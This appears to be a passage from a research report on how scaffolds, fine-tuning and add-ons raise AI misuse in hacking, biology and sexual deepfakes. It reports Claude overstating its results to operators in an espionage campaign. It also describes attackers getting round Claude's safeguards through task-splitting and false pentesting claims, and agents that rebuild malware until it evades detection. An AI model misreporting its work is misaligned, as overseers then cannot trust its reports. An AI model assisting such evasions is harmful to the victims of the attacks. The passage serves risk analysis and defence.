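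The 40% figure is weak evidence about current models or serious targets, because Qwen2.5-Coder dates from 2024 and the puzzles were written for teenagers. In a single attempt at harder sets, the model failed an average of 193.5 out of 200 university-level puzzles and 37.4 out of 40 from other competitions. Raising the number of rounds from 10 to 30 solved fewer than two additional puzzles in either set. These methods helped most where the model already succeeded fairly often.

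Newer models are much more capable before any modification. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking task the best models could complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend. Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest tasks, which take an expert eight hours or more, on every attempt. With a model this capable, modifications would have little room to produce a 40% gain on student puzzles. They can still matter on harder work, as larger token budgets did on simulated company networks. AISI also warns that its simple scaffold understates what the models can do.

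Wei and colleagues may also have understated what attackers could do in 2025. They left out web browsing, human advice and reinforcement learning, all of which a real attacker could add. The effect of further training is especially hard to predict. It produced large gains for the Feyospace models but negligible ones for gpt-oss.

### A low-skilled intruder in 55 countries

*AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), from Amazon's cloud-computing business AWS, describes a real campaign that succeeded by attacking many targets. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking individual or small group broke into more than 600 FortiGate devices in over 55 countries. These devices are firewalls, which control the traffic between an organisation's network and the internet.

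The intruder got in through firewall management pages that the owners had left open to the internet, protected only by weak or reused passwords, and did not exploit any flaw in the firewalls themselves. The intruder then entered internal networks, copied complete password databases at several organisations and tried to reach their backup systems, which is often a preparation for ransomware.

AWS rated the intruder's technical ability as low to medium. The intruder used at least two commercial AI services to write the software and plan the attacks. In one case, the intruder gave a model a full map of a victim's network, including working passwords, and asked how to get further into it. The amount of custom software would normally suggest a well-funded development team, but the programs were crude and failed in unusual conditions.

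The models' plans were technically accurate, but the intruder could not adapt them when a victim's network differed from what the plan assumed. Attempts against patched or well-defended systems mostly failed, and the intruder moved on to easier victims. AI let the intruder attack more systems and work faster, but it did not provide an expert's ability to handle the unexpected.

The intruder reportedly used software called ARXON to connect the models to hacking tools. Amazon's account does not mention any such software, and the reports trace back to a post of 21 February 2026 on the security blog Cyber and Ramen. Aviatrix lists the post as a source, with a title beginning *LLMs in the Kill Chain*. Ampcus Cyber's *AI-Powered Hacker Compromises 600+ FortiGate Devices Worldwide* also cites it and describes ARXON as an MCP server that linked the models to attack scripts and kept a lasting record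 of targets. In an earlier phase, in December 2025, the intruder used a public attack framework instead.

According to Cyber Security News (2026), the blog reported that DeepSeek wrote the attack plans while Claude assessed victims' weaknesses, and that a second program scanned many devices in parallel. The software had processed over 2,500 devices in 106 countries, though the intruder did not necessarily break into all of them. CyberInsider's *Hacker used AI to breach 600 FortiGate appliances across 55 countries* credits the findings about ARXON to Hunt.io, a security company, so it is also uncertain who made the discovery.

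If these reports are right, the models provided the code and the plans, while the custom software stored memory and passed information between the models and the tools. The intruder chose the goal and directed the work. AWS judged that an operation of this size would previously have needed a much larger and more skilled team. This informed opinion concerns AI assistance as a whole, and nobody has estimated how many of the break-ins depended on ARXON. Criminals used ordinary software to scan the internet for weak passwords long before they had language models.

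### The espionage campaign run through Claude Code

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a more skilled group, which Anthropic believes was sponsored by the Chinese state. In September 2025, the company found that the group was using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

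Claude Code already provided a capable model and an agent loop. The attackers built a framework around it that divided each attack into small tasks, gave them to sub-agents and combined the results. MCP servers connected the agents to hacking tools, most of them ordinary open-source programs. The framework could resume an operation after several days without a person having to reconstruct what had happened.

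The same framework helped the group evade Claude's safeguards, because each small task looked legitimate on its own. The operators also claimed to be testing computer security for legitimate firms. These deceptions got Claude to take part but did not make it better at hacking. The gain in capability came from the tools, the coordination and the stored record of each operation.

Human operators chose the targets, approved the move from scouting to attack, authorised the use of stolen passwords and decided which data to take. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, while an operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. But Claude often exaggerated its results. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators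 had to check its claims.

Outside security researchers criticised the report for including too little evidence for others to check. It does not name the victims or include indicators of compromise, the technical traces, such as network addresses, that other organisations could look for in their own records. Anthropic inferred the 80% to 90% figure from the speed, volume and pattern of requests and did not publish the calculation. The company also had a commercial interest in its conclusion that defenders should use AI, although the report was unflattering about Claude's reliability.

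The claim that an agent did most of the routine work is plausible, but the exact percentage deserves little weight. The agent's share of the work is also a poor measure of uplift. Ten minutes spent choosing the right victim may matter more than hours of scanning, and a skilled state-backed group could have done much of that scanning with conventional software.

Anthropic later compared this group with other attackers in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which gave risk scores to 832 accounts that the company had banned between March 2025 and March 2026. The espionage group scored the maximum of 100, and the average was 46.8. The group used 30 hacking techniques, but dozens of medium-risk attackers each used about as many. Guru and colleagues attributed the group's higher score to the scaffold that linked its techniques together.

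This is only one case, scored with a system that Anthropic designed and that counts the model's contribution as part of the risk. The sample was also selective, since the researchers included only accounts with enough detail to analyse. Still, most of this misuse looked more like ordinary programming help than the largely automatic attacks in the most dramatic stories. About 67% of the accounts had used Claude to develop malware (malicious software), while only 6.5% had used it to move from one machine to another inside a victim's network.

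### How the approach spread in 2026

By September 2026, Anthropic had found the espionage group's methods in use among every type of attacker it investigated. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) adds that public frameworks now provide much of the same scaffolding to anyone who downloads them. Attackers no longer need the skill to build their own. The table separates the contributions in four of the cases.

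| Attacker | The model | The added software and instructions | The people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage group | Wrote malware, carried out parts of break-ins and sorted stolen data | Agents that noticed when security products detected the malware and had it rebuilt; reusable skills for routine work | Directed operations and refined the skills |
| Chinese-speaking group that included students | Looked for unknown flaws and wrote code to exploit them | Program-analysis tools, lasting memory, parallel sub-agents and laboratory copies of targets | Set up the research and took part in break-ins |
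| Data thieves linked to the ShinyHunters group | Made sense of unfamiliar systems and wrote scripts to extract data | Automatic collection and testing of leaked passwords and access keys | Set broad goals and extorted victims |
| Lone French-speaking political hacker | Helped develop an attack on a previously undocumented flaw | A framework for managing sub-agents, run on stolen API keys | Chose political targets and directed the agents |

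The Russian group combined unlimited private attempts with a live operation. When a security product recognised its malware, agents altered and rebuilt the program until the product no longer detected it, and only then made it available for use against victims. Defenders normally slow attackers by learning to recognise their tools, which forces attackers to make new ones, but automatic rebuilding makes this much less work. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and took email records from at least eight. According to Anthropic, Microsoft had described one of the group's methods of theft in July 2026, so part of the account has outside support.

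The Chinese-speaking group also practised on copies. Its agents repeatedly examined security products and network equipment, wrote attack code and tested it in a laboratory. In one such project, they found more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month. At least two members of the group were undergraduates, but one of them had interned at a security company, so the group's results don't show what a complete novice could achieve.

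In one case, the data thieves went from a single stolen access token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Another affiliate broke into a software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Some of the thieves also stole victims' keys for AI services and used them to run further attacks. The political hacker relied entirely on stolen keys for a month and took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. The price of long runs did not hold these attackers back, because someone else paid for the tokens.

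Anthropic chose these cases because they were unusually notable, so they are weak evidence of how common such attacks are. Anthropic could also see only what the attackers did with Claude. Unit 42, a research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found an attacker who had set up at least four Chinese models as well as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. An attacker with several models can keep using the same methods after one developer closes an account.

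None of the hacking cases involved Anthropic's most capable models, Fable and Mythos, which have stronger safeguards against harmful hacking. Attackers committed serious theft with less capable models after connecting them to tools and stolen passwords. The accounts do not show how much less the attackers would have stolen with the same models in an ordinary coding scaffold.

### Defenders use the same methods

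Security teams use similar agents to find flaws before criminals do. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) traces this automation back at least to a 2016 contest run by DARPA, a US defence research agency, in which software found and exploited flaws by itself. Language models have made such automation far more flexible. According to AISI, defenders using the models of early 2026 reported significant advances in finding flaws. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has published advice on using AI to find them.

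Defenders have some advantages in using these methods. A company can make unlimited copies of its own software, give an agent the source code and let it retry for weeks without worrying about detection. It can also test a repair by having the agent attack the program again. Fine-tuning can also help defenders, as the experiment on placing network decoys showed.

Attackers and defenders may use the same scaffold, and what matters is what they do with the results. One of the data thieves claimed to have collected legitimate bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the thief had broken into and extorted. To keep these tools available for defence, Anthropic lets security professionals apply to use Claude for work that its safeguards might otherwise block. Anthropic's own investigators used Claude extensively to analyse the data from the 2025 espionage campaign.

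Finding a flaw protects no one until somebody has written a fix and the owners of affected systems have installed it, but an attacker can use the flaw at once. Better flaw-finding also would not have helped the victims of the FortiGate campaign, whose firewalls had weak passwords and exposed management pages. AWS recommended closing those pages to the internet, changing the passwords and requiring two-factor authentication, all standard advice long before attackers had AI.

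## How far do modifications raise the ability to cause biological or chemical harm?

Language models that can operate biological design software match or beat experts on several steps of computer-based design. Fine-tuning has restored some of what one biological model's developers had deliberately left out. Public research has not shown that giving models these tools or fine-tuning them brings anyone closer to a working weapon. In the largest laboratory trial so far, novices with AI completed a chain of experiments no more often than novices with only the internet. Nearly all of this evidence concerns biology, and much less is public about chemistry.

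### Models that advise and models that design

A general language model such as Claude or GPT mostly gives advice. For instance, it can explain a published method or suggest why an experiment failed. A biological design model works with sequences and structures instead of text. AlphaFold 3, for example, predicts a protein's shape from its sequence, and other models propose new sequences that should fold into a chosen shape. Scientists use these models in work on antibiotics, vaccines and enzymes.

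Righetti, Lukosiute and Black explain in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that biosecurity researchers at first treated language models and design models as separate risks. Language models would "raise the floor" by giving novices access to existing knowledge, while design models would "raise the ceiling" by helping experts design more dangerous pathogens.

Improving either kind of model alone has limited effect. A better adviser still mostly provides information people already know, and a better design model is no use to someone who cannot prepare its input or interpret its output. An agent can overcome both limits by calling the design model as a tool, much as Coscientist called laboratory software. People without the training to run the design model can then use it, and experts can try far more designs. The benefits are just as real, since agents have already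 used such tools to design working nanobodies, which are small antibody-like proteins.

Nobody has measured how much the combination adds to dangerous abilities. *DRYLAB-Bench* (2026) argues that earlier tests could not measure this because most of them tested only knowledge or limited the tools to side tasks. The closest figure comes from the *Crucible* study, in which tools doubled or tripled models' scores on general chemistry tasks.

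### Agents that operate design tools

*Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models on a protein-design project with potential for misuse. The paper does not publish the hazardous details. The study split the project into one planning task and eight practical ones, and gave each model ten attempts at each task. Seven models, all from Anthropic or OpenAI, refused every task. Eleven human experts did three of the tasks without AI, with one to four hours per task. The table gives average scores out of 1 for the experts and the two best models.

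| Task | Experts | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning the whole project | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Running a design program | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Choosing the most promising designs | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

The models' lead in planning may partly reflect how the plans were graded. Another model scored them against a checklist, which rewards thorough answers. Language models write such answers in seconds, while a person with an hour to spare may not write one as thorough.

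Gemini 3 Pro was the only model to earn full marks at least once on all eight practical tasks. Its chance of doing so on every task in a single run was small, however. Multiplying its eight success rates gives

$$1 \times 1 \times 0.3 \times 0.3 \times 1 \times 0.5 \times 1 \times 0.6 \approx 0.03$$

or about 3%. The two weakest steps both required biological judgement about the protein itself. This estimate is generous in that each task began with the correct result of the one before, on a computer where the software was already installed. It is harsh in that it demands a perfect score every time and allows no second attempts.

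The four open-weight models did worse, and two of them often stopped before calling any tool. When Cai and colleagues excluded those runs, both models averaged above 0.95 at running the design program, higher than the experts. Few runs remained after the exclusion. But a better scaffold can sometimes correct early stopping, so the scores that include those runs may understate what a modified version could do.

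*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models with biologists on practical molecular biology. The biologists had up to five hours per task and averaged 0.33 out of 1 at designing pieces of DNA that would join together correctly, and 0.20 at programming a laboratory robot. Every model beat the median biologist on both tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 got the design task right in all ten runs, and two other models got the robot task right in all ten.

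The comparison with biologists is weaker than it looks, because only 12 experts attempted the first task and nine the second, and some of their failures were programming errors. Agents also still struggled with longer tasks. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, found that agents could fetch the right DNA sequences from online databases but had trouble designing a complete construct, for example because they put the parts in the wrong order.

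### Fine-tuning on data that developers left out

Fine-tuning a general language model for biology has had mixed results. Most of the improvement in gpt-oss came from letting it browse the web and removing its refusals. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) found that training a weaker open model on a stronger model's harmless outputs can increase the weaker model's harmful abilities.

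Researchers have also fine-tuned a biological model directly. Evo 2 is an open-weight model that predicts the next letter in a DNA sequence, much as a chatbot predicts the next word. Its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants, so that the public model would not help anyone to design a dangerous one. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, fine-tuned it on a small collection of the missing material and measured its perplexity, which comes from the same loss that training software uses:

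$$\text{perplexity} = e^{\text{average loss}}$$

DNA has four letters, so a model that guesses at random has a perplexity of 4, and one that is always right and certain has a perplexity of 1. Fine-tuning lowered the median perplexity from 3.84 to 2.16 on genomes in the fine-tuning data, but only from 3.83 to 3.55 on 12 related genomes that the model had not seen. This suggests that most of what the model learned was specific to the genomes it was trained on, and that it learned only a little about viruses in general. Even the small improvement on unseen genomes is uncertain evidence of general learning, because a version fine-tuned on viruses that infect bacteria reached 3.73, and the difference between the two versions was not statistically significant.

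Black and colleagues also tested whether the model could predict which mutations would have a particular harmful effect in a virus absent from all its training data. When comparing a mutation that had the effect with one that did not, the fine-tuned model ranked the harmful one higher about 59% of the time, while the unmodified model did no better than chance. A specialised tool for this task did so 80% of the time, so someone with access to it would have gained nothing here from the fine-tuning.

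An ability returns more fully when the new data closely resemble the target. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) reports that Evo 2 quickly learned to predict the sequences of viruses closely related to those in its fine-tuning data. For more distant relatives, much longer training improved predictions partially in one case and not significantly in another.

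They also had the model rank mutations by their effects and compared its rankings with laboratory measurements. Fine-tuning raised the average correlation from 0.034 to 0.164, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement. That closed much of the gap with a model whose developers had not removed such data. But a correlation of 0.164 accounts for less than 3% of the variation in the rankings. Wei, Siegel and Henderson, in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, call even a correlation of about 0.2 far too low for reliable malicious use. Fine-tuning partly elicited ability the model already had, since the researchers found useful signals inside the unmodified model that did not show in its ordinary output.

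The work is becoming easier. Lukosiute, an AI engineer with no background in biology, used Claude Code to repeat the experiment by Black and colleagues in one weekend, for about $760. The agent did most of the difficult parts and never refused. Perplexity on unseen genomes fell from 3.60 to 3.09, though with so few genomes this could be chance. Lukosiute also benefited from training code that other scientists had published since the original study. Righetti and colleagues judged that the result added little risk, because other public models already made better predictions of this kind.

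Righetti and colleagues are less sure what will happen when agents start to build new biological models. They estimate that AlphaFold 2 would now cost as little as $50,000 to train, while the protein structures it learned from took decades to collect and cost about $12 billion. If harmful abilities depend on data that nobody has yet gathered, better coding agents will not produce those abilities. They think a lack of data may well be the main constraint, but that this probably varies from one biological problem to another.

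### What laboratory work has confirmed

Researchers have tested a few of these results in a real laboratory. Liu and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini write programs for a robot that joins pieces of DNA, using a standard commercial kit. A human assistant told the model where everything was and passed on error messages until the program ran. All three attempts produced the intended DNA. The model did better in the laboratory than in simulation, apparently because the robot's software forced it to fix its mistakes, whereas in simulation it did not always check its work. AISI has also confirmed in a laboratory that selected AI-written protocols are feasible.

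These tests show that models can give usable instructions for known procedures, but not that a newly designed protein or organism would work. Cai and colleagues did not make any of their designs, to avoid creating something dangerous, and scored them partly with other prediction software. A design can score well and still fail in a living cell. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes a similar test of a more recent model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms, again only in simulation.

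Benchmark scores also don't measure the practical work surrounding a task, such as obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory, noticing contamination and deciding whether a disappointing result came from a bad plan or poor technique. They don't measure whether an untrained person could use a model's answer either.

### Controlled trials with novices

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. It was unclear how much this would help a novice in a laboratory (METR, 2026). Earlier hands-on studies were short or had ten participants or fewer.

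Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, the participants attempted five tasks that used harmless materials to simulate the steps of producing a virus. They had a fully equipped laboratory and safety training but no technical instruction. The AI group could use the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers.

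Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), a difference well within chance. AI use came closest to a clear benefit in growing cells. In that task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner.

This is weaker evidence of no effect than it sounds, because so few people in either group finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with outstanding forecasting records and 47 experts in biosecurity or virology, whose forecasts averaged roughly 12% without AI and 27% with it.

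The AI group was ahead on partial progress, at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A large effect is therefore unlikely, but a modest one is quite possible.

Trials on computer-based work have found much larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tasks, some of which took up to 13 hours. Ten participants from non-scientific backgrounds alternated between working with and without AI, and the other 47 worked under only one condition. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts without AI on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison, although the experts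 had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The models often did better alone than novices did with their help, which means many participants were not using them as effectively as they could.

AISI compared laboratory protocols written by people without a scientific background, some using AI and others using only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high with AI. If 20% had succeeded with only the internet, their odds would have been 1 to 4, and multiplying those odds by 4.7 would give a success rate of about 54% with AI, which is 2.7 times as high. AISI's report does not state the sample size.

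All three trials tested general models as their developers supplied them. None compared a modified model with the original, so the trials give only indirect evidence of what modification adds. Hong and colleagues warn that their result does not estimate the worst case, or what would happen if someone added scaffolds and laboratory tools.

### Is hands-on skill still the main barrier?

Tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people acquire by doing and find hard to write down, may explain the gap between the two kinds of trial. A model can describe how healthy cells look, but a beginner may still not recognise them. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits this explanation. Those who used AI lost some confidence in it between the second week and the last, while those without it became more convinced that it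 would have helped.

*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) answers that "tacit knowledge" lumps together very different skills. Someone can learn to measure liquids or keep samples sterile in days with a teacher and weeks without one, while learning to diagnose a failure that no manual covers may take years. The paper points out that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and argues that misuse would not necessarily require the rarer skills.

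The laboratory trial partly supports both sides. More than half of the novices without AI learned to grow cells, which researchers had expected to be hard for beginners. But about 94% of all participants failed to complete the three core tasks, even with the necessary equipment and unlimited attempts.

It also matters whether the novices failed because of poor lab technique or bad advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined participants' notebooks and conversations for one task, which began with choosing the right materials on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly, and 12 of them (21%) completed the task. But many of the 56 had requested several options and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 reached the bench with a plan that could have worked, so the success rate for the practical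 part may have been as high as 41%. The people who chose well were probably more careful in general, so the others might not have done as well even with better advice. Still, the models had often been wrong, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the same mistakes.

A newer model, a tool for checking sequences or a better scaffold can correct wrong advice. None of these improves a beginner's manual skill, though models that interpret photographs may help with some of the judgement. AISI reports that by mid-2025 models had overtaken experts at troubleshooting from images. It also found in its own studies that novices who consulted a model more were more likely to succeed, while Hong and colleagues found no such link in the one task where they looked for it. Laboratory robots could eventually remove some of the manual work, but a person still had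 to set up the robot in the DNA experiment.

Trained scientists are not held back by a lack of manual skill. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026, in which scientists used Claude for biological research that raised concerns about weapons. Such scientists may gain more than novices from an agent that runs unfamiliar software. Among the ABLE experts, the seven who met the preferred level of experience with such programs averaged 0.94 at running one, while the other four averaged 0.72. The groups are very small, but the gap suggests that even a qualified biologist can lack the software skill that the best agents now have.

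## What harm have modified image models done?

People have used modified image models to make fake sexual pictures of real women and children. The public evidence links added capability to harm more directly here than in hacking or biology, because making and sharing such a picture is itself abuse, while an attack plan or laboratory protocol does damage only if someone can carry it out.

It is also easier to see what the modification contributes. A general image model has learned little or nothing about the faces of most private people, so it can produce a recognisable likeness only if someone supplies pictures of the person. Those pictures can be used to train a small add-on file. Many newer tools need no add-on and work from a single uploaded photograph, so add-ons account for only part of the harm.

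### Why a small file is enough

Stable Diffusion and Flux, two families of open-weight image models, start with random noise and remove it step by step until a picture matching a text description remains. Their original training teaches them how faces, bodies, clothes and light look in general, so an add-on for one person has to supply only what distinguishes that person's appearance. Other add-ons supply an artistic style or a kind of sexual content.

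Most of these add-ons are small LoRA files. Anyone who has the base model can download one and use it on a private computer, where no company sees the requests. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports that tutorials and model descriptions advertise training with as few as 20 photographs and in as little as 15 minutes on a consumer-grade computer. The study did not test these hobbyists' claims.

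Forgers could already fake such pictures with photo-editing or face-swapping software, but it took skill. Once one person has trained an add-on, any number of others can use it by typing a description. Add-ons therefore make the most difference for people who could not have made a convincing fake themselves.

### The Oxford study

Hawkins and colleagues, at the Oxford Internet Institute, studied openly shared add-ons and other model variants. They collected every model that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models. Nearly all of these were meant to produce lifelike pictures of identifiable people. There were 34,439 of them by the end of 2024, and users had downloaded them 14.9 million times since November 2022, an average of about 430 times each. Four in five used LoRA. New uploads jumped in August 2024, when Flux came out, and reached almost 2,400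 in December.

The researchers also labelled 15,349 variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux by hand, using their names and descriptions on Civitai and Hugging Face. They left out variants with few downloads. About 2,080 were made to depict identifiable people, 96% of them women. Such variants made up 7% of the Stable Diffusion variants and 29% of the Flux variants, and fewer than 200 of them were on Hugging Face.

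The most downloaded models mainly depicted actresses and musicians, but the top 100 accounted for only about a tenth of all downloads. More than 1,000 of the "Celebrity" models had tags referring to Instagram, and at least one depicted someone with fewer than 10,000 followers there.

The data do not measure how many sexual images people made. Hawkins and colleagues generated no pictures, for ethical reasons, and someone who downloads a model may make no images with it or thousands. Uploaders had tagged only 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models "sexy", and well under 1% "nude" or "nsfw" (not safe for work). But Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people, so uploaders had a reason to omit such tags. The person who downloads a model also decides what to make with it, whatever its tags. The count depends on uploaders' tags and misses anything people share privately. It is strong evidence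 of demand for models of particular women, but only indirect evidence of how much abuse followed.

### Child sexual abuse imagery

The evidence of harm to children comes mainly from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation with legal permission to examine child sexual abuse material. In December 2025, its analysts found 202 models on one dark-web forum, according to IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026). Some reproduced the likenesses of identified abuse victims, child actors or young athletes.

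One survivor, now in her twenties, was sexually abused between the ages of three and eight. Offenders have trained image-model add-ons on images of the abuse and given the add-ons away, so strangers can keep producing new abuse images of her. Some image files record which model and add-ons produced them, which ties those images directly to a modification.

The IWF identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025. Of these, 3,443 were videos, compared with 13 the year before. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reported that the IWF found 6,310 images in the first half of 2026, 40% more than the 4,512 it had found in all of 2025. Girls appeared in 98% of those for which analysts had recorded age and sex. The IWF said some showed children under two.

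These counts cover only what analysts found and checked, and they have not risen steadily. The 2025 total was 14% higher than the 2024 total, according to IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026). Since almost everything found in 2024 was a still image, this implies about 7,000 images that year, well above the number found in 2025. The jump in early 2026 therefore partly reflects a low starting point.

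The totals also do not separate the output of fine-tuned models from that of unmodified ones. The evidence for blaming modification comes from the models themselves and from what analysts see in offenders' forums. The IWF reports that offenders in these forums still prefer open models because they can train these models on abuse images and run them offline.

### What happened when sites removed the models

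In April 2025, under pressure from the companies that handled its card payments, Civitai stopped people from earning money on content depicting real people and made that content harder to find, as the news site 404 Media reported in *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. It still lost its card processor, and from 23 May users could no longer buy the site's currency by card, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off by Credit Card*.

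That month Civitai banned all models of real people, citing new laws and pressure from payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. The Oxford researchers welcomed the ban in an amendment to their press release, *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators* (2025), and expected all the models in their study to disappear from the site. The journalist Emanuel Maiberg reported that Tensor.Art, a similar site, also changed its policy under pressure.

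Many of the models soon reappeared elsewhere. Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, and 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found over 5,000 of them on Hugging Face in July 2025. Volunteers had organised to save the files before the deadline and uploaded them under generic names that hid who they depicted. Hugging Face alone hosted about a tenth of the deleted models, so the total share that survived was probably higher.

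Sharing of add-ons and similar resources also rose briefly on the anonymous forum 4chan in July and August 2025. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) treats this as a possible effect of Civitai's ban.

A wider search suggests that copying between sites is routine. Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, searched eight sites and found 23,947 image models advertised for purposes that at least one major site prohibits or restricts. About 41% had copies on other sites. An archive that publishes no content rules still offered about 12% after the original site had banned them. Many models moved to that archive on 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai tightened its policy.

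The total of 23,947 includes models for legal pornography and for copying protected characters, and it counts versions and copies separately, so it is not a count of abusive models. The researchers put 1,105 models in a category for sexual content involving minors and only 935 in the category for real people's likenesses.

That last figure is far below the 34,439 "Celebrity" models on Civitai alone in 2024. The drop does not show how many models were permanently deleted, because the two studies searched in different ways and a keyword search misses models with disguised names. It does suggest that fewer people now advertise such models openly. Losing a large, searchable catalogue probably deters casual users, but determined ones can still find copies. No study has measured whether the removals reduced the number of abusive images.

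### Harm from tools that users did not modify

*From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) cites an estimate that people used Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to generate 3 million sexualised images without any add-on over 11 days in December 2025 and January 2026, including 23,000 of children. This figure is not comparable with the IWF's count of images that analysts checked individually against the law, because it is an estimate and "sexualised" can cover more than nudity. Even so, a popular service with weak safeguards can evidently produce abusive images much faster than makers of add-ons can.

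Phone apps have made it easy to produce fake nudes. Researchers at Cornell and Georgetown tested 155 face-swapping apps from Apple's and Google's stores and found that 109 could make them, according to beSpacific's *Most faceswap apps in Apple and Google stores* (2026). In Spain in 2023, 20 girls aged 11 to 17 came forward as victims of "nudify" apps, which digitally undress people in photographs. Eleven boys had helped make or circulate the pictures.

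Hugging Face stores models and hosts apps that run them in a web browser. In the summer of 2026, the nonprofit AI Forensics gave the nine most popular image-editing apps there an AI-generated picture of a woman and requested a topless version. Seven produced one, according to *Unmoderated by Design* (2026). Senator Maggie Hassan then asked Hugging Face how it had reviewed such apps before they went public, in a letter published by the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026). In August, AI Forensics built a prototype that automatically finds apps capable of producing these images, which suggests that a host could screen for such apps.

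Even in these cases, a company or hobbyist may have fine-tuned the model behind an app before people used it. Cui and colleagues give a better idea of which models people use. They collected 24,105 AI-generated sexual images and videos from a 4chan board over 41 days in early 2026. Detection software attributed over 40% of the images to the Stable Diffusion family and two-thirds of the videos to another open model.

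The fine-tuned models shared on the board overwhelmingly depicted female celebrities, but 55.8% of the images and videos showed people who were not celebrities. Shared add-ons for particular people therefore cannot explain most of the abuse of private individuals. The videos typically started from an ordinary photograph, which supplies the person's likeness without any training. Add-ons for a kind of sexual content may still have contributed, but the study does not measure how much.

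Cui and colleagues contrast the 55.8% with 4.7% in earlier research and infer a major shift towards ordinary victims. Part of the difference comes from the choice of site, since a major site in the earlier research allowed only celebrities as targets. The software that identified celebrities was right only 88% of the time on a test set of 100 images, so non-celebrities may not be a majority, though they are still a large share.

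Modifying a model now adds little for someone who wants a fake nude of an adult and has one photograph, because ready-made tools can already produce it. Modification still matters where commercial services block or record requests, because a fine-tuned model on a private computer avoids both. The IWF has seen offenders warn one another against using online services such as Grok to make child abuse imagery, for fear of being identified.

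### What carries over to language models

Add-ons for language models are also cheap to train, small and easy to copy. Their supply can be as concentrated as that of image models, where one account uploaded 975 of the models in the Oxford count and half of the uploaders shared only one. A few skilled people can supply hacking scaffolds or fine-tuned models to many who could not have made them. In both fields, someone modifying a model for a narrow purpose can ignore damage to its other abilities.

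However, an add-on has to supply much less to reproduce a person's likeness than to help with hacking or biology. The image model can already draw people, and a few photographs contain all the other necessary information. Breaking into a network takes a long chain of correct decisions, and OpenAI's extra training on 264 hacking exercises barely improved gpt-oss. In biology, the necessary data may not exist.

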